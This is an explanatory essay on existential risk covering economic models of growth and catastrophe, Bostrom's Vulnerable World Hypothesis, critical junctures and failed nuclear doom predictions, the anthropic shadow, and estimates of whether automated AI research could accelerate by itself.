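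Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for a fall in risk is economic. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Some economists think that pollution follows this pattern, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. They call this hump an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a similar curve for existential risk.

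The simplest model leaves out policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and humanity passes through every level in order. The total hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year. Humanity has an 82% chance of getting through if the crossing takes 200 years, and a 90% chance if it takes 100. If people stop partway, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year for ever and catastrophe becomes certain.

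This result assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case where it doesn't. Suppose protection improves on a fixed schedule, so that the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, protection doesn't keep up with it. The total hazard is then infinite, so the acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

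In the model with policy, a planner decides what share x of possible consumption people enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

h = c·A^α·x^β,

where A is the level of technology and c is a constant. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles while x stays the same, so does the hazard. If people keep their old level of consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the hazard falls by half. This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise people can't keep reducing the hazard unless consumption falls towards zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

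The planner's choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, the benefit people can get from consumption has a ceiling, so the planner eventually gives up a growing share of it for safety, and the hazard falls exponentially. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, like the risk of one sixth divided by n, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off and catastrophe is also certain. A small change in γ can therefore decide whether humanity has any chance of surviving for ever, even though the model contains no point of no return.

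In their example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 more years and then falls. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. The 65% is only an illustration, since they chose some of the parameters to produce today's 0.1%.

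Thorstad's criticisms concern an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, which allowed that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if research ran into diminishing returns too quickly. Thorstad objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of danger, when most of the risk comes from technology. *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on the draft, replies that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage until somebody uses them. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers much of this objection. But Thorstad also argued that safety research can create new dangers. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for example, could also direct them towards it.

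The assumption that policy is optimal is harder to defend. Safety benefits everyone, so each country has reason to let others provide it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the draft, Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that poor coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

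The reasoning so far also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, speed may make no difference. Suppose humanity will carry out six experiments, each with a 5% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all six is about 74% whether they take six years or sixty. Stopping after three would raise it to 86%. Faster development raises the risk if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, and lowers it if they are less dangerous that way. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

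2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, treats this as an argument against pausing technology. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and in their model growth makes people safer largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

Their comparison also covers all of future time. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the case for speed may fail if risk is low now but would later peak at a very high level, as it might with advanced AI. The survival formula supports this over limited periods. A society that stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would have more than a 65% chance of lasting 4,000 years, although catastrophe would eventually be certain. At 0.1% a year, its chance of survival would fall below 65% after about 430 years.

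### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful threshold claim in this literature. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

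Bostrom imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he also realised that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if Szilard had kept quiet, other scientists would soon have had the same idea. If a government had closed physics departments, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed anyone who kept them. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

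According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its present "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation. And people's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

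The hypothesis posits a threshold past which devastation is extremely likely, though not certain, unless the world changes. Crossing that threshold also depends on continued technological development. Bostrom writes that the hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed". He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Devastation can also fall far short of an existential catastrophe. It includes the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

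He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many actors gain from slightly harmful actions that add up | Ordinary emissions that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
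| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors would miss | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

For Type 1, the threshold may be a matter of degree. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation that any one of a number of actors could end. If a thousand actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the hazard is 0.1% a year and civilisation has even odds of lasting about 700 years. With 100,000 such actors, it has even odds of lasting about seven. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, a civilisation that would otherwise have had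 even odds of lasting 600 years has even odds of lasting only about 190. The danger in this model rises steadily, so a threshold marks the point where someone judges devastation likely enough.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and much stronger global governance. He thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe.

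Changing motives would also do little against Type 1. Suppose a new weapon is equally likely to let one person kill about a million people, ten million, a hundred million or billions, a range of nearly four factors of ten. Halving the number of people who want to use such a weapon helps only where the remaining half are too few to cause a catastrophe, which is about one case in thirteen. This agrees with Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%.

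This leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for signs of danger, and officers respond. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Surveillance inside each country would not be enough to solve the first-strike problem, which would require an authority that could enforce agreements between states.

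### Disputes about the urn and the way out

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the hypothesis, points out that the hypothesis's implications depend on how one interprets the urn. If every ball has the same small chance of being black, whatever colour the others are, the urn is a version of the constant-risk argument with inventions in place of centuries. If that chance is one in a thousand, the chance of drawing no black ball in a thousand draws is 37%, and it tends to zero as the number of draws grows.

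Real inventions give more warning than draws from an urn. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, by using a rough map of what the parts do and which tend to fail. Bostrom also allows for clues about a ball's colour, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he thinks this would only delay catastrophe if destruction remained easier than defence even with the most advanced technology. Ćirković admits that a complete map is far off, so his proposal does not yet remove the danger.

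Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a physicist who suffered in China's Cultural Revolution comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilisation, so intrusive surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. But a novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and if a single person could destroy civilisation, a less repressive society would still need to stop that person.

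The most common complaint is that Bostrom recommends universal surveillance. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replied that he claims only that such surveillance would be necessary if a single use of a biological weapon could kill billions. Bostrom says he has not settled whether more surveillance and stronger global governance would be good overall. Even the biological case may have another solution, because he also says that a vulnerability ends once people can afford technology that prevents unacceptable damage.

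People could also wait until a black ball appears before building such a system. Bostrom answers that the system would take many years to build, while the warning might be only hours or days. He suggests building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, though he accepts that this could make tyranny more likely. A careful project in calm times might also prevent a worse one in a crisis. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe. A system that prevented devastation but created a substantial risk of such a tyranny could worsen humanity's long-term prospects.

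## What history shows about turning points and failed predictions of doom

Political scientists developed a theory of turning points, or critical junctures, to explain why similar countries ended up with different parties, welfare systems and regimes. Several outcomes are still possible at a critical juncture, so none is yet inevitable. Saying that catastrophe was certain from some date therefore implies that any critical juncture had ended by then.

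### Critical junctures in political science

In 1991 Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier used the idea of critical junctures to explain the political development of eight Latin American countries. They defined these as periods of significant change that typically take different forms in different countries and are hypothesized to leave different legacies. The junctures they studied lasted between nine and 23 years.

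Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) defines a critical juncture more strictly, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or after. The period must be short compared with the process that follows, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one that arrives the next year.

James Mahoney and Paul Pierson attribute the lasting effects of turning points to path dependence, in which an early choice reinforces itself. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the more reason the rest have to join them, until everyone does. Capoccia and Kelemen add that in politics, powerful people often make such choices. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's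 conquests spread it across much of Europe. Such rules can still change, as Sweden showed when it switched from left to right in 1967.

A critical juncture doesn't make its outcome certain. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that the probability of the outcome must be below 1 at the start of a self-reinforcing path, because otherwise reinforcement couldn't increase it.

Hillel Soifer, in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2012), distinguishes two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints and make large changes possible. Productive conditions determine which change people make while the constraints are loose. A lost war that discredits a government might be a permissive condition, and the plans of the parties competing to replace it might be productive ones. If the constraints loosen but nobody has both a plan and the strength to carry it out, the opportunity passes.

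Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, which are thresholds that a slow process eventually crosses. The probability of the outcome rises steadily as the process nears a tipping point, so no short period stands out as the time when choices mattered most. If AI capability reached a dangerous level through thousands of small decisions, the threshold could be real, but no single choice would have been decisive.

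### How to test a claimed juncture

A researcher who claims to have found a critical juncture has to show that people could have chosen differently and that a different choice would have changed the outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend studying alternatives that decision-makers had available, considered and narrowly rejected. The researcher should change as little else about history as possible, and should not trace the consequences so far ahead that other things would surely have changed too. Archives can help, since they may hold as much about the options leaders rejected as about the ones they took.

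Their model case is Henry Turner's study of Germany in January 1933, the month that ended with Hitler's appointment as chancellor. Turner concluded that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy but could still have had a military government. The army could have kept order, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazis were losing votes. Turner found that the dozen or so people who made the decisions that mattered could have made them differently. So even after full democracy was out of reach, outcomes much better than what followed were still possible.

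A famous decision may not be a critical juncture. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides conflicting national law. Today's European legal order could not exist without those doctrines. But the court had a constant motive to expand European law and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have established them later. Capoccia and Kelemen find a better candidate in a clause of the 1958 Treaty of Rome that lets national courts refer questions to the European court. A low-level German customs official suggested the clause.

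They also propose a score for comparing junctures:

C = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀).

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If one month of decisions raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 60%, and the outcome arrives twelve years later, the score is about 1.6. A one-hour meeting that raises the probability from 90% to 95%, ten hours before the outcome, scores about 0.1. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores. The formula makes explicit what historians already weigh when they argue about which moment was decisive, and it shows why the last decision before a disaster may not be the most important one.

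A critical juncture does not have to lead to change, because a period of real openness can end with the old order restored. Capoccia's research on Europe between the wars included democracies that survived a crisis as well as ones that collapsed. Someone who studied only the collapses would see every crisis end badly.

Hindsight can mislead researchers because they usually start from a known outcome and work backwards, which makes it easy to find a moment that seems to have decided everything. Kathleen Thelen and others have also objected that institutions can change completely through slow processes, such as when governments add new rules on top of old ones year after year. Capoccia and Kelemen accept this objection. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes a more basic complaint, that it is hard to know exactly what scholars mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some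 outcome.

### Predictions of nuclear disaster

Eminent people said after 1945 that nuclear disaster was certain unless the world changed radically, and enough time has passed to check.

The first important warning was accurate. In June 1945, before any atomic explosion, seven scientists sent the American government the Franck Report. They predicted that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to catch up. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) noted that the Soviet Union took almost exactly four years after Hiroshima to catch up.

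The philosopher Bertrand Russell also thought that if politicians had accepted the report, "none of our subsequent terrors would have arisen". This claim about a critical juncture does poorly on Capoccia and Kelemen's tests, because people proposed international control but leaders did not come close to choosing it. By Russell's own account, Churchill and Roosevelt ignored similar appeals from the physicist Niels Bohr. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* reported that after Hiroshima, President Truman promised that the three countries with the secret would keep it until they found a way to control the bomb. The Soviet Union had already started its own bomb programme.

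In 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the bomb project, published *One World or None*. The one-dollar paperback, with essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others, sold 100,000 copies. Its title allowed only two outcomes. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue lists the last chapter as "Survival is at stake", and Time's *Science* column called the book a "hair-raising warning of swiftly approaching disaster". The scientists reasoned that any technically advanced country could build the bomb and that no defence against it would ever be adequate. Einstein wanted a supranational army, and the physicist Leo Szilard wanted an international body of scientists to monitor arms.

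In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would have united the world. He was more cautious in 1961, when he wrote of an age in which humanity "is living, and may soon be dying".

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said governments faced a choice. They could restrict nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop testing, and accept some risk. If they failed to agree, the arms race would accelerate, and China and several other states would have stocks of bombs within six years. "Within, at the most, ten years," Snow said, "some of those bombs are going off." He said he was speaking as responsibly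 as he could and called this outcome "the certainty."

Snow was not a fatalist. He claimed conditional inevitability, and he made the claim to persuade scientists to speak out while there was time.

### What happened instead

Within three years, part of Snow's condition no longer held. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most other countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them today.

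Strictly speaking, nobody can test Snow's prediction as he stated it. But much of the situation he feared came about anyway. The superpowers went on testing underground, China exploded its first bomb in 1964, and the world's stock of warheads grew from about 20,000 in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has set off a nuclear explosion by accident.

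Snow's mistake was partly mathematical. He argued that if enough states make enough bombs, some will go off "through accident, or folly, or madness". A constant annual risk makes an explosion certain eventually, but not necessarily within ten years. The risk would have to be about 37% a year to make an explosion within ten years 99% likely. At 1% a year, the chance over ten years is less than 10%, and it takes 69 years to reach 50%. Snow called his conclusion a statistical truth, but he gave no estimate of the annual risk, which he needed to justify the ten years.

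Russell's three possibilities did better as a warning than as a forecast, since the century ended with humanity alive, civilisation standing and no world government. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), the physicist Ivan Oelrich judged that world government is not necessary to deal with nuclear dangers. He thought the original essays were remarkably good on technology, foreseeing cruise missiles and the difficulty of missile defence. Their great weakness was that none foresaw the Cold War. The contributors imagined several wary powers in shifting alliances, where deterrence would be much less reliable than it seems to have been between two powers.

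Oelrich wrote that in 2007 both countries still kept thousands of warheads on hair-trigger alert, and that they had missed a historic chance to disarm when the Cold War ended. In Soifer's terms, the permissive conditions for disarmament existed without the productive ones.

Judging a warning by whether it came true is complicated, because the warning may have helped to prevent the disaster. Snow wanted a test ban, and campaigners who shared his fears helped to make one politically possible. To the extent that they succeeded, the failed prediction counts in their favour. This defence is weaker for people who said that only world government could prevent disaster, because states kept their sovereignty and weapons, and more modest measures were followed by decades without nuclear war.

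### The near misses

Those decades included some very dangerous moments. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the best documented, because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings with his advisers. On the recordings, they discuss air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the military chiefs press for an attack, both before and after Kennedy settled on a naval blockade. An attack therefore meets the test for a good counterfactual, because the decision-makers had the option, considered it at length and rejected it.

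During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and his advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. This became public only in the 1990s. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

The evidence is weaker for the submarine incident in which Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo. American naval records confirm that destroyers dropped practice depth charges and that the submarine had to surface. But the account of the captain ordering the torpedo prepared comes mainly from one officer's recollections, which were published forty years later and which other submariners have questioned.

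An accident nearly fulfilled Snow's prediction within a month of his speech. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons engineer who reviewed the accident concluded in a 1969 memo that only one low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. The government released the memo in 2013.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the error to sunlight reflecting off clouds. The public account relies largely on what Petrov and his former commander recalled in the 1990s. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar to confirm any warning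 he gave. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nobody would have decided on nuclear war from the data of a single system. That may be too reassuring, since tension was very high that autumn and the leaders would have had only minutes, but the documents do not establish that Petrov alone prevented a war.

The Cuban missile crisis also shows how a near miss can lower later risk. Both governments learned how slowly their messages travelled in a crisis, and within a year they had agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. The two-week crisis was probably a critical juncture by Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, and its effects have lasted for decades.

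### Wrong, lucky or both

People commonly conclude from this history either that the forecasters were wrong or that they were right about the danger and the world was lucky. Both can be true. If the actual chance of disaster was 60%, a forecaster who called it certain was wrong, and a world that escaped it was lucky.

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which at least limits how large the risk is likely to have been. If the annual chance of use was constant, we can calculate how likely 81 years without use would be for any given chance, and what that chance would mean for the next hundred years.

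| Annual chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

An annual risk of 10% is almost impossible to reconcile with 81 years without a catastrophe. If the risk was 4%, the world has been very lucky, and if it was 1%, the chance of getting through those years was roughly even. The record hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, because it is only about twice as likely at the lower figure, yet the two imply very different futures. The record is therefore good evidence against near-certain doom but poor evidence that the present arrangements are safe. The real risk has also risen and fallen with politics and technology, so any single figure is an average that may not describe the coming decades.

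Near misses add information because there have been more of them than wars. If ten incidents had each carried a one-in-three chance of war, as Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis did, the chance of escaping all ten would have been less than 2%. If each had carried a 10% chance, it would have been 35%. A long list of near misses is therefore evidence that things often go wrong, but also that the average incident was probably less likely to end in war than the most frightening accounts suggest. Nobody knows how many incidents remain secret, and many on the public lists were never close to causing a war.

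### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers and scientists think survivors can't trust such a record at all, because if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this argument a mathematical form. Let P be the probability that a disaster happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity would survive it. Given that humanity is still here, the probability that the disaster happened is

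PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to one in eleven, or about 9%. Survivors who took that figure for the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They suggest that the lack of very large, recent impact craters may be an example, since an asteroid big enough to leave one would have prevented humans from evolving.

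*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes and disputes the argument that surviving the Cold War tells us nothing about how dangerous it was. According to this argument, even if humanity destroyed itself in 99% of possible worlds, everyone asking about the danger would live in the remaining 1%.

Survivors find fewer disasters in their past than the real rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low. Thomas (2024) shows in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that these two effects cancel out.

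Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, each of which had a 90% chance of ending life on Earth. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in eleven. Life would survive all 22 periods about 15% of the time at the lower rate, but only about twice in a million times at the higher one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. Among histories with survivors, a count of two eruptions is more likely at the higher rate, and favours it by about 15 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1, the same ratio people would get by counting eruptions and ignoring the anthropic shadow. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues considered the 15 to 1 ratio from the eruption count but neglected the 79,000 to 1 ratio from survival.

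Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whose existence did not depend on life surviving on Earth. She sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time and infers that the risk there is low. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence, so they should draw the same conclusion, even though they could not have observed life on Earth ending early.

Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and that his result depends on taking a side. The practical difference can be modest, though. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to estimate the rate of planet-destroying cosmic events in a way that avoids the supposed bias. According to Thomas, their method puts the average interval between such events at 2.5 billion years or more, with 95% confidence. The simple method, which treats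 our survival as ordinary evidence, gives 4.5 billion years.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow hardly matters for nuclear weapons, because the shadow hides only disasters that leave no observers. If the bombs Snow predicted had gone off, almost everyone would have survived, so the absence of such explosions is ordinary evidence about the risk. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an underestimate of only 6%. They focus on natural disasters, and say that deep history generally reveals little about the dangers people create.

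### An event with no precedent

Superintelligence is a danger of that last sort, and nobody has built it yet. Humanity would be equally likely to have survived this long whether building it would certainly cause a catastrophe or would be harmless, so survival so far is not evidence for either view. Similarly, a physicist in 1944 could not have learned how dangerous the atomic bomb would be from the roughly 300,000 years that humans had survived without one.

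The long list of failed predictions that the world would end is weak evidence about a new danger that works differently from past ones, although people sometimes argue from it. Every prediction of extinction on the list has to be false, because nobody would have survived to add a true one. The list does show, for the reason Thomas gives, that past dangers were probably not overwhelming. Snow's failed prediction is more informative, since people could have survived to see it come true. It is mainly evidence against his reasoning, which treated an eventual risk as imminent and allowed only two courses of action. Governments took a third, combining partial agreements with a continuing arms race.

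The nuclear case refutes the idea that a civilisation that gains the power to destroy itself must do so within a generation or two, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general law. But one case can't show that such civilisations always avoid destroying themselves.

History is most useful for the parts of a new problem that have precedents. For example, hostile governments managed to agree on limits in the middle of the nuclear arms race in 1963. How far that precedent carries over to AI depends on features of the technology. Nuclear bombs are hard to make, unlike the easily made ones Bostrom imagines in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Deterrence works on leaders who expect to lose their own cities if they attack. A warhead has no aims of its own, whereas the people who most fear superintelligence are afraid of what it would try to do.

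## Whether AI progress has a threshold beyond which it accelerates by itself

Economists and AI researchers ask whether AI progress has a threshold past which it would keep speeding up even if nobody added more chips or hired more researchers. Nobody can observe superintelligence yet, so they study the question by measuring how fast AI is improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI itself.

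### From Good's argument to a chain reaction

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI progress could accelerate by itself past a threshold in a 1965 essay. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

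This argument has a gap, because a machine might design a better successor and yet each further improvement might take ten times as long as the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, later made the missing condition explicit by comparing self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Let k be the average number of further fissions each one causes. If k is 0.9, a burst of 1,000 fissions leads to 10,000 in total and then dies out. If k is 1.1, the number of fissions grows 2.6-fold every ten generations until something stops it. A small change to the pile can move it from one case to the other. When Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, k was about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes or so until they shut it down.

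The analogy needs one change, because fissions die out when k is below 1, whereas AI progress would continue for as long as anyone worked on it. For AI, the question is whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI systems did the research.

### How the loop works and what slows it

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain the loop in terms of the effective research workforce, which grows as AI systems get better and faster at research. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system almost at once, while an improved chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

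Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

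The main force against self-sustaining acceleration is that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, people have needed far more research to keep up the same rate of progress, because they make the easiest discoveries first. AI researchers have already made one-time gains by removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

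### The returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, measure which force is stronger. If r is 1.5, for example, software efficiency doubles 1.5 times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Each doubling of software then has two effects. It doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. It also makes the next doubling harder, so that it needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. Each doubling therefore takes

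2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This number is below 1 when r is above 1, and above 1 when r is below 1.

If r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. That can't happen, so physical limits must bring r below 1 before then. If r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

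| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for software to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | about 12 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | about 2 years and 2 months |

Progress is still fast by ordinary standards when r is 0.8, since a thousandfold improvement in 12 years would transform most industries. But progress slows over time when r is below 1 and speeds up when r is above 1.

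The same reasoning gives the share of research AI must do before progress speeds up by itself. Assuming human and AI effort add together and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, the pace rises only if AI supplies more than 1/r of the total effort. That share is two thirds if r is 1.5 and about 91% if r is 1.1. If r is below 1, no amount of automation is enough, so there is no threshold.

### Estimates of r

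Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of AI research in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research group. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

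The 90% intervals for the three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third rules out a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each area, which is a rough proxy. Their data also come from years when the supply of chips grew rapidly. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more with large amounts of computing power than with small ones. The estimates may therefore count as software progress some gains that researchers could not repeat with a fixed stock of chips. But they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

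Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to correct for such problems in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from an estimate of 1.4, based on how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to train image-recognition systems. They doubled it because better training also makes AI systems more capable, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would diminish as software improved. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

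The final value is close to the starting value only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the first correction, the remaining steps would give about 0.6, on the other side of the threshold. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results.

Two estimates of r above 1 can also describe very different explosions. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up takes about eight and a half doublings of software, assuming that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for chips, so doubling effort raises the pace by only about 23%. With the same r and this weaker response, eight and a half doublings would make progress only about 1.6 times faster. The threshold is r = 1 in both cases, but progress accelerates much more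 slowly past it in the second.

In Forethought's model, much of the speed comes from a jump at full automation, when software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. That jump happens even if r is below 1, though progress then slows down again. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software can improve by at most 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten, r drops below 1 before software has improved a hundredfold.

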